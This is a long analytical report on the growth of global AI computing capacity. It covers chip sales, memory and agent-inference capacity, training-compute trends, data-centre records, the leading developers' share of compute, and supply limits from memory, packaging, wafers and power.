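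Customs records are especially useful because importers have to file them regardless of what chip designers disclose. Epoch AI has begun using them to estimate where chips end up. It finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the US and about 10% went to China, including chips that China makes itself. These are shares of the total, so they don't show how fast the total has grown.

The independent evidence supports growth of 2x to 3x a year, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 2.5x from 2.2x or 2.8x. The choice between those figures depends almost entirely on Epoch AI's model and Nvidia's disclosures.

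### Peak operations and useful work

Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show how much useful work they can do, because H100-equivalents measure only peak speed. If chips achieved a constant fraction of their peak speed, the growth rate would be unaffected. But if that fraction fell from 40% to 30% over two years because memory hadn't kept up with processors, useful computing would grow only 2.2x a year while peak computing grew 2.5x.

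Running a large model shows why memory matters. To produce each token, a short piece of text, the chips must read all of the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each and spread across 20 H100s. Reading the parameters takes about 27 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

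The usual remedy is to serve many customers at once. The chips read the parameters once and use them for every request in the batch. In this example, the batch would need several hundred requests before the arithmetic took as long as the reading.

But each request also needs its own memory. Models store intermediate results for the text they have already processed in a KV cache, so that they don't have to process it again for every new token. The cache grows with the text. This is a particular problem for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and adding the results to a growing record.

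Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have the same peak speed and each counts as one H100e, but the H100 has 80 GB of memory and the H200 has 141 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB and one with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, though both count as eight H100e. If a model takes up 500 GB, the first server has 140 GB left for caches and the second has 628 GB, enough for about 4.5 times as many conversations of the same length.

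The links between chips matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. The chips that share it have to exchange results for every token, and they sit idle when the links are slow. Agents add to this traffic. SemiAnalysis explains that their requests reuse a very large part of the earlier text, so an operator has to send each request to a machine that already holds the right cache or move the cache between machines quickly. When the chips' main memory is full, the operator has to move caches to slower memory or disks and back. A standard benchmark with one short request and one short answer measures almost none of this.

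Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, is an attempt to account for these differences. It is a model of how much agent work a chip can do given its processing speed, memory and links to other chips. Combining the index with the chip sales data gives these results for the year to mid-2026:

| Measure of the world's stock | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
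| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 2.6x | 8.7 months |
| Capacity for AI agents | 4.6x (4.2x to 5.1x) | 5.5 months (5.1 to 5.8) |

Both rows use the same chip counts, so the difference comes from the improvement in the chips. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, but in the index it has 8 times an H200's capacity for running agents. Per unit of peak computing power, a GB300 therefore has about three times an H200's capacity for running agents.

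The growth rate is uncertain mainly because the index estimates performance with a model instead of measuring it. In the test with Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If older chips also fall short by half, the error cancels and growth is still 4.6x. Growth would be lower if the shortfall were specific to the newest systems, whose software has had less time to improve.

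A rough calculation gives growth in agent capacity of about 3.9x instead of 4.6x. It assumes that every Blackwell chip was predicted to have the GB300's threefold advantage but achieved only half of it, while older chips performed as predicted. It also uses Blackwell's share of the stock's peak computing power, which was about half in mid-2026 and, in the January data, 27% a year earlier. Growth of 3.9x is below the published interval but still well above the 2.6x growth in peak computing power, so agent capacity almost certainly grew faster than peak computing power. The size of the difference is uncertain because one test with one model isn't enough to correct the index.

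The result also depends on the kind of agent. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agent workloads differ substantially in how much memory capacity and bandwidth they need for a given amount of computing. These needs differ between a chatbot and an agent that operates a computer, and they also depend on the design of the underlying model. Adding memory to a chip therefore helps some of these uses much more than others.

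Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, and found that demand appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Its performance figures were for racks of GB200s and GB300s, which supplied about 40% of the world's peak computing power, so the estimate for the other 60% is less certain. Newer models can also need more or less computing per token, which changes how many tokens the same chips can produce.

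Peak operations are still the best available measure of chip supply, because they can be compared across designers and years and don't depend on which software or AI model is running. The 4.6x figure is more relevant to how many agents the world can run, but it covers only one year and shouldn't be applied to training, which has different memory requirements. Both measures may become harder to use as chips specialise. Nvidia designed its Rubin CPX specifically for inference, and a chip built for one part of the work can look much better or worse than an H100 depending on which part is measured.

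## Why the leading developers' compute grows faster than the world's total

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, according to Epoch AI. The compute sold each quarter has grown only half as fast since 2024. The two rates can differ because training compute depends on more than the supply of chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved × length of the run

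Even the number of chips a developer has can grow faster than the world's supply does if the developer takes a larger share, as long as other users have chips to give up.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

To see what drove the growth, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the ten largest training runs at any time since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Log share |
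|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| The three multiplied | 3.65x | | |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | |

The three factors multiply to less than the measured growth, leaving about 1.14x a year unexplained. This is probably because developers don't publish all three figures for every model, so each trend uses a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product of the three factors grew 4.27x a year, slightly more than the direct measurement.

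Better use of the chips could also explain some of it. The fraction of peak speed that developers achieved rose about 1.1x a year, which would bring the product to 4.0x. But Epoch AI had this figure for only 22 models and left it out of the main analysis.

The gap is larger if you compare the 3.65x with the 5x growth since 2020, but the 5x figure covers only language models, starts two years later, and follows the top five models instead of the top ten. When Epoch AI repeated its analysis with the top five, the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth instead of 40%, so larger clusters probably explain part of the difference.

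The computing power behind a large training run, meaning the number of chips multiplied by their speed, has grown 2.4x a year. That is close to the 2.3x annual growth in the stock of Nvidia's chips since 2019. On these figures, the largest runs used a fairly constant share of the world's chips, and their total compute grew faster than the world's mostly because the runs got longer.

On the 5x trend, by contrast, developers must have been using a growing share of the world's chips for one model as well as training for longer. Epoch AI found that the largest language models' training runs have become 1.4x longer each year since 2020, and dividing 5 by 1.4 leaves 3.6x a year for everything else. Longer runs and a growing share of chips probably both contributed, but the data aren't good enough to say how much each did.

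Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Epoch AI believes that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer could instead start later with better chips and training methods. On the current trend, the largest models' runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x.

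### The largest supercomputers

Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim studied the machines that developers train on. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), they collected data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

| | Growth per year | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 |
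|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 2.5x | 1 | more than 50 |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6x | | |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9x | about $200 million | $7 billion |
| Power | 2.0x | 13 MW | 300 MW |

Summit was a US government machine for scientific research, and Colossus belongs to xAI. The fiftyfold increase from Summit to Colossus took about six years, which is 1.9x a year, well below the fitted trend of 2.5x. Summit was unusually large for its time, so comparing only the record holders understates how fast the top ten grew.

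Speed growth of 2.5x a year doesn't look like enough to support growth of 4x to 5x in training compute. The study accounts for the difference as follows:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Leading supercomputers, 16-bit speed | 2.5x |
| Only those owned by companies | 2.7x |
| Company systems at their fastest number format (8, 16 or 32 bits) | 3.0x |
| The same, multiplied by 1.4x longer runs | 4.2x |

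The result matches an earlier estimate that training compute grew 4.2x a year from 2018 to 2024. The leading government and university systems grew only 1.9x a year, so part of the explanation is that AI companies bought faster machines than other owners did. Another part is lower precision, which lets the same number of chips perform more operations.

Developers could also use a larger share of each machine. Throughout the period, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, assuming that a run achieves 40% of peak speed. The required speed grew 3.4x a year and the machines' speed grew 3.0x, but the difference was not statistically significant.

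The study's main weakness is that its dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Adding one large missing machine could noticeably change the measured trend.

### The record for a single data centre

The largest sites have grown faster since the study ended. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3x a year), and the record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3x a year).

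| Date | Record holder | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |

The seven-month figure comes from only ten observations. When Epoch AI simulated errors in the size and opening date of each site, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. The central estimate is higher than the growth rate of world compute, but the low end of that range isn't.

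The largest site's share of the world's compute roughly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026. In September 2024 the largest site had 100,000 H100e, about 2% of all the compute sold by then. Colossus 2 has about 4% of the roughly 38 million H100e sold by September 2026, if third-quarter sales were near 10 million.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW, behind Amazon's 1,037 MW site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips provide less computing power per watt than Nvidia's newer chips.

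A record for one site is also an imperfect guide to the largest training run, because a company can divide a data centre among many jobs or connect several sites to train one model. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion could then reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, but the record would have grown only 2.2x a year from November 2026.

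### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were using fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation, assuming that chips take three months to install. The rest served other AI developers, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose adverts and videos for social media.

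The estimate covers all the chips a developer uses for research, training and inference. Most of them belong to someone else, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI had to work from other evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the details of a newer version:

- **OpenAI: 1.74 million H100e.** OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling and divided the power among them. A megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or about 480 of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200, which provide 1,210 H100e.
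- **Anthropic: 1.19 million H100e.** A memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumed that about half of this powered Trainium2 chips and the rest Nvidia chips and TPUs, for an average of 865 H100e per megawatt.
- **xAI: 0.62 million H100e.** Most of this was at the company's two Colossus sites in Memphis, where Epoch AI estimates there were about 550,000 H100e.

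The total is about 3.5 million H100e, or 22% of the compute in operation. If chips took two quarters to install instead of one, the share would be 30%.

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable, because a separate calculation from the company's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less reliable, partly because it comes from a competitor. The memo also implies that Anthropic had about 74% as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. It may have paid less for its chips or added much of its capacity late in the year.

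Two more large developers, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, belong to companies that use AI chips for many other purposes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind and 1.0 million for Meta's lab. Adding them brings the leading five developers' total to 6.1 million, or 38% of the compute in operation. Both estimates depend heavily on guesses about how Google and Meta divide up their chips, and DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

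Epoch AI also estimated how much compute the five developers had at the end of 2024. This table compares the growth of three of them with the world's:

| | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth | Share of world, 2024 | Share of world, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5x | 8% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8x | 9% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7x | 4% | 7% |
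| All three | 1.0 million | 4.5 million | 4.4x | 21% | 28% |
| World, in operation | 4.9 million | 16 million | 3.3x | | |

The world total for 2024 is the compute sold by that September in Epoch AI's January data, which allows the same quarter for installation.

OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, but its computing power grew 4.5x because many of the new chips were Blackwells. The rest of the world was buying Blackwells too, so better chips alone can't explain why OpenAI's share of the world's computing power rose. OpenAI also spent more than twice as much on computing as in 2024.

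However, the evidence that OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's is weaker than the table suggests. Estimates based on its cloud bills put its compute at 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which would mean it grew only 3.2x in 2025. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, while the spending method requires inferring how fast the bill was rising at the end of each year.

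OpenAI's share probably didn't rise much in 2024 either. Its compute grew 3.7x that year, from 103,000 H100e, while the world's working compute grew roughly 4x after the surge in chip sales. The claim that developers' total compute is outgrowing the world's therefore depends mostly on a single year.

### Whether training compute still grows 5x a year

Epoch AI still gave the 5x figure on its dashboard in November 2026, but it isn't clear that the trend has continued. In May, Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025. Its largest published estimate is still the 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

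If the largest training run had grown 5x a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. About half a million H100e could perform that many in four months, at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. Colossus 2 alone has three times that capacity, so a shortage of chips wouldn't have prevented such a run.

But a developer may have better uses for its chips than one very large training run. OpenAI gave research and development a larger share of its compute in 2024 than in 2025, when it split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference. Even in 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If inference's share keeps growing, the largest run could grow more slowly than the developer's total compute.

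The 5x trend therefore describes 2020 to early 2025 well, but it is only an extrapolation for 2026. The developers' total compute is easier to track, and it was still growing quickly. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about 4x in 2026, based partly on outside forecasts that each would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If they did, the two companies would together have nearly 12 million H100e, or about 30% of the world's working compute, up from 18% a year earlier.

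### How long the developers' share can keep rising

Suppose that the leading developers start with 25% of the world's compute and grow 3.5x a year while the total grows 2.5x. Their share is then multiplied by 3.5 ÷ 2.5 = 1.4 each year, and the time until they use everything is

years to 100% = ln(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

which is ln 4 ÷ ln 1.4, or 4.1 years. Growth at these rates would run into trouble earlier than that, because everyone else would have to give up their chips:

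| Year | World's compute | Developers' compute | Developers' share | Growth of everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25% | |
| 1 | 250 | 88 | 35% | 2.2x |
| 2 | 625 | 306 | 49% | 2.0x |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1,072 | 69% | 1.5x |
| 4 | 3,906 | 3,752 | 96% | 0.3x |

Other users could still expand for the first three years, but more slowly than before. In the fourth year, they would have to lose more than two-thirds of their compute. The leading developers' growth would have to slow by then unless most other users went out of business or became customers of those developers.

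The timing depends a lot on the inputs:

| Starting share | Developers' growth | World growth | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5x | 2.5x | 4.1 |
| 25% | 3x | 2.5x | 7.6 |
| 25% | 4x | 2.5x | 2.9 |
| 22% (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) | 4x | 3x | 5.3 |
| 38% (the leading five) | 3.5x | 2.5x | 2.9 |

In what it called a naive illustration, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and that their compute grows 4x a year while the world's total grows 3x. The two companies would then use about 80% of the total within five years. Much of the world's compute is already committed under long contracts, so taking it over could be slow and expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Such deals only move chips from one leading developer to another, so they don't raise the leading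 developers' combined share.

Once the leading developers' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Training compute could still grow faster for a time if they used a larger part of their own chips for each run. But if runs had also reached their maximum useful length, training compute would eventually grow about 2.5x a year, half its rate since 2020. The developers could avoid this slowdown only if the world's total grew faster, which would require even larger increases in spending on chips.

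### Whether training budgets are growing too fast to be profitable

The cost of training has risen more slowly than the number of operations because chips now perform more operations per dollar. Epoch AI estimates on its dashboard that training costs grow 3.5x a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth of 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. That estimate includes staff and energy as well as hardware.

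Whether such growth makes business sense depends on how much more customers will pay for better models. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that trains one language model and sells its output. The company chooses the model's size and the amount of training data. A larger model trained on more data attracts more demand but costs more to train and run.

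The most important unknown is γ, a parameter that describes how the price customers will pay rises with quality. At γ = −1, each equal step in quality adds the same amount to the price, while at γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same amount, so equal steps add less and less.

Hao and Merrill assumed that computing per dollar improves 1.37x a year and that better methods triple what developers can achieve with each operation. The most profitable training budget could then grow by up to 4.11x a year if γ = 0, or 7.59x if γ = −1. (The paper's formula gives about 8.6x for γ = −1.) They concluded that the 5x trend in training is too fast if γ = 0. The limit equals 5x when γ is about −0.77.

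But the limits are in dollars and the 5x is in operations. The comparison changes when both are in the same unit:

| | Growth in dollars | Growth in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at γ = 0 | 4.11x | 5.6x |
| Limit at γ = −1 | 7.59x | 10.4x |
| Training compute since 2020 | 3.65x | 5x |

Growth in training is below both limits in either unit, so it doesn't follow that training is growing too fast at γ = 0. Training budgets could still be the wrong size, because the limits only cap growth, and a company that already spends far too much can stay within them.

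The result could also change if other assumptions fail. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the limits would fall to 3x at γ = 0 and 4.66x at γ = −1. Growth of 5x in operations would then cost 5x as many dollars, so training would be growing too fast in both cases. If developers ran out of new training data, cheaper computing would lower the most profitable budget, because the company would have no reason to train a larger model and would pay less to train one of the same size.

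Finally, the company in the model has no competitors. Just to keep its customers, a real developer may have to spend more on training than a monopolist would.

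## Whether the growth can continue

If AI compute sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the world will have about 340 million H100e by the end of 2028, up from 20 million at the end of 2025. A memory shortage is currently the main limit on chip production, and leading-edge chip factories will probably be the next bottleneck. Even if suppliers overcome both, buyers would have to spend about $1.1 trillion on chips in 2028 and find enough electricity to run them.

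### How much the growth rate matters

Small differences in the growth rate lead to very different forecasts. This table shows the stock in millions of H100e, starting from 20 million at the end of 2025.

| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles every seven months | 66 | 215 | 710 |
| Stock doubles every nine months | 50 | 127 | 320 |
| Sales grow 3.3x a year | 64 | 209 | 690 |
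| Sales grow 2.5x a year | 53 | 136 | 340 |

The last two rows are safer because Epoch AI measured those rates for sales, not for the stock. Both rows start from sales of about 13 million H100e in 2025, which follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled that year. The current rate is uncertain, and the stock would reach about 255 million H100e by the end of 2028 at 2.2x a year, or about 450 million at 2.8x.

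In the New York Times, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues gave a much lower figure of about 200 million H100e by the end of 2028, though they also assumed that the stock doubles every nine months. The newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly* dates their article to 29 July 2026. Growth at that rate from 20 million on that date gives about 190 million by the end of 2028. But the stock had reached 20 million H100e seven months earlier and was probably about 28 million by mid-2026. Starting from 28 million, the same rate gives about 280 million.

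The article also puts the stock at 2.4 million H100e in March 2024. Doubling every nine months from there gives 21 million in July 2026 and 194 million at the end of 2028, so all three figures may come from one trend line. If so, the line is too low, because the stock doubled about every seven months between March 2024 and the end of 2025.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published in April 2025. In its supplement on computing power, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25x a year. This came from two factors:

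- **Better chips, 1.35x a year.** Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 but to contain 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times the speed per unit of silicon, spread over three years.
- **More chips, 1.65x a year.** This is growth in the total area of silicon. Dean expected suppliers of packaging and memory to double their capacity each year, but divided that by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

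The forecast has done well so far, though growth has been slightly faster than Dean expected:

| Date | Dean's forecast | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| September 2026 | 33 million (interpolated) | about 38 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million, if sales stay on trend |

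The first two estimates are running totals from Epoch AI's January data. Between March 2025 and September 2026 the stock grew about 2.5x a year. If it reaches 50 million by the end of 2026, sales would have to grow only about 1.7x in 2027 for the stock to match Dean's forecast of 100 million. Faster growth would make the forecast too low.

Dean's result is good for a forecast built from supply-chain figures, but simply extrapolating the existing trend would have been about as accurate. Two months before Dean published, Epoch AI had estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing 2.3x a year.

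The world has slightly more compute than Dean predicted, but has probably paid more for it and used more power than he expected. He forecast that the total cost of each H100e would fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026, but performance per dollar may have been almost flat that year. He also expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts for 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI found that the first 15 million needed over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, or roughly 20 gigawatts for whole data centres.

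### Packaging, memory and leading-edge logic

An AI chip needs a logic die (the processor), stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of these the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025.

| Input | Share used by the four designers | World supply | When a chip needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
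| Advanced packaging | over 90% | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 8 weeks before shipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% by value | about $35 billion in 2025 | at least 8 weeks before shipment |
| Leading-edge logic | about 12% | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers a year | 16 weeks before shipment |

The last column gives production times, but adding capacity takes much longer. A shortage of memory or packaging can reduce chip shipments after about two months, and a shortage of logic after about four.

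**Packaging** was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC, which does nearly all of this work, increased its capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (midpoint estimates). The shortage eased during 2025, although the four designers still took 80 to 85% of supply.

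Packaging capacity therefore grew about 1.9x in 2025. Multiplying that by Dean's 1.35x for better chips gives compute growth of about 2.5x, the same as the current trend. If TSMC keeps expanding at that pace, packaging alone shouldn't slow growth much.

**Memory** has been the tightest limit since 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have sold nearly everything they can make. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the machines for them.

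US chip designers could expand in 2025 partly because new export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, leaving more memory for everyone else. They can't gain much more this way, because they were already using nearly all of the world's supply by the second half of the year. Chip production can now grow only as fast as memory production unless designers use less memory for each unit of computing power. Recent chips haven't reduced that amount much. A B300 has 288 GB, or about 115 GB per H100-equivalent of computing power, compared with 80 GB in an H100 and 141 GB in an H200.

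Memory is also becoming a larger part of what a chip costs to make. Epoch AI found that it rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. A memory shortage can therefore slow growth both by limiting the number of chips and by making each one more expensive.

**Leading-edge logic** is likely to be the next limit. AI chips used only about 12% of the supply in 2025, so their designers could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. But Rubin and other new chips will put more pressure on 3-nanometre production, the most advanced TSMC process that AI chips use.

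A rough calculation shows how long designers can keep taking capacity from other products. Suppose AI chips need 1.9x as many wafers each year, while total supply grows 15% a year, Dean's estimate. AI's share would then grow by a factor of 1.9 ÷ 1.15 = 1.65 each year:

| Year | AI's share of leading-edge logic |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% |
| 2026 | 20% |
| 2027 | 33% |
| 2028 | 54% |
| 2029 | 89% |

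Other buyers would resist well before the share reached 89%, and the 3-nanometre lines could fill up sooner. Dean expected limited wafer supply to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. With chips still improving 1.35x a year, compute would then grow about 1.7x a year, doubling every 16 months. TSMC could avoid some of this slowdown by building factories faster, but it would have to expect AI demand to last long enough to pay for them.

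### Electric power

Chip production can continue during a power shortage, but buyers may be unable to use the chips. In a comment collected by the investor Tunguz, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that he might have chips he couldn't plug in because he had no buildings ready for them. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet said in February 2026 that power, land and the supply chain were all constraints. If unused chips pile up, buyers will eventually order fewer.

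At 2.5x annual growth, buyers would add about 325 million H100e from 2026 to 2028. One megawatt of data-centre capacity can power Nvidia GB200 systems totalling about 1,210 H100e. If computing power per watt improves 1.3x a year after 2026, the new chips would need about 180 gigawatts at 2.5x annual growth, or about 360 gigawatts at 3.3x.

SemiAnalysis expects much less growth in data centre power than the current trend in AI computing would require. According to Satariano and colleagues, it estimates that data centres of all kinds used 64 gigawatts in 2025 and will use four times as much by the end of 2030, an increase of 192 gigawatts over about five years. If the current trend continued, AI alone would need nearly that much new power in three years.

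The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because data centres usually draw less than their full capacity. But if AI used about 25 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and took all of SemiAnalysis's projected increase, its power use would grow about 1.5x a year until 2030. With chips doing 1.3x as much computing per watt each year, compute in use could grow about 2x a year. On this forecast, the 2.5x trend can't last until 2030.

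Power could be especially tight in the US. Dean predicted that AI would need about 50 gigawatts there by the end of 2027, compared with at most 9 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2024. He expected US generating capacity to grow by only about 70 gigawatts, from 1.28 to 1.35 terawatts, so AI would need most of the increase. AI could still get that much power, because companies can build their own power plants or use existing ones more.

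Planned data centres suggest that builders expect to find the power. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces a forecast by Epoch AI that the record for a single site will return to its earlier trend by late 2027 or early 2028. However, a few very large sites can get power even if there isn't enough for everyone.

An older study by Epoch AI examined limits including chip production and power, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times as many as Grok 4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. The study doesn't imply that 2.5x growth will continue, because a developer could carry out such a run with a larger share of the world's compute even if the total grew more slowly.

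### The case that demand is outrunning supply

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the capacity to supply tokens was growing 3.4x a year and demand for them about 10x. It concluded that a shortage of computing power was likely to come soon, if one hadn't already begun.

For supply, Epoch AI imagined that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. It worked out how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data. For a rack of 72 GB200s producing 1,000 tokens for each of N users, who each submit 8,000 tokens of input, the times in milliseconds are

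arithmetic = 1.5 × N

moving data = 869 + 0.5 × N

The chips can move data and do arithmetic at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines their speed. Up to about 870 users, moving data takes longer, and adding users increases the rack's output. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer, and the rack produces at most about 670,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI then added a method that drafts several tokens at a time, adjusted for real test results, and arrived at 400,000 tokens per second per rack.

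The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request contained little text, but only 500 million with the very long requests that coding agents can generate.

Demand is harder to measure. Exponential View estimates that AI providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens per second, but most of these are probably input tokens. Epoch AI assumed eight input tokens for every output token when it converted Google's figures. The comparison below applies the ratio for each type of request to the world total. The last column shows the time until demand catches up with supply at Epoch AI's growth rates, calculated as ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4).

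| Input and output tokens per request | Supply (output tokens per second) | Demand (output tokens per second) | Supply ÷ demand | Years until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 0.56 billion | 36 | 3.3 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 0.19 billion | 31 | 3.2 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.04 billion | 13 | 2.4 |

By this measure, a shortage was more than two years away. But the comparison assumes that all the Blackwell chips are available to answer requests and that frontier models need no more computing than Kimi K2.6. If only half of the chips were available and the average model needed four times as much computing, demand would catch up in about five to seventeen months. The older and non-Nvidia chips that Epoch AI left out would delay the shortage, and so would using small models for the many requests they can handle.

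The argument for an earlier crunch relies more on potential demand. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The high end is two-thirds of supply if requests are medium-length and eight times supply if they are very long. But most employers may not pay for that much use.

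Demand may also not keep growing 10x a year. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's monthly token counts, which stood at 9.7 trillion in May 2024 and had passed 3.2 quadrillion two years later, a rise of about 330-fold. If they rose about tenfold in the second year, they rose about 33-fold in the first, so growth was already slowing.

Revenue has grown more slowly than token use. Exponential View's figures show AI revenue growing 4.2x in a year, not much faster than Epoch AI estimates computing capacity is growing. Customers are using far more tokens partly because tokens have become cheaper, and some would stop using them if prices rose.

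Still, Anthropic was already short of capacity in 2026, and developers' revenue was growing fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. That gives developers a strong reason to keep buying compute, but physical limits still constrain how fast memory makers and power companies can expand.

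### The case that growth will slow

Even if suppliers can make enough chips, buyers may not be able to pay for them. At 8-bit precision, performance per dollar has improved about 1.4x a year, so for compute sales to grow 2.5x a year, spending has to grow about 1.8x a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). At that rate, chip purchases would rise from $196 billion in 2025 to about $1.1 trillion in 2028. If chips made up the same share of hyperscaler capex as in 2025, capex would have to reach about $2.4 trillion that year, twice what analysts expect.

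If analysts are right and capex instead levels off at about $1.1 trillion from 2027, compute sold would grow about 2x a year on average from 2025 to 2028, but only about 1.5x in 2028. The stock would reach about 225 million H100e by the end of 2028. After that, with spending flat, compute sold would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, doubling about every 25 months. Analysts greatly underestimated capex in 2026, so this is better treated as a low scenario than the most likely one.

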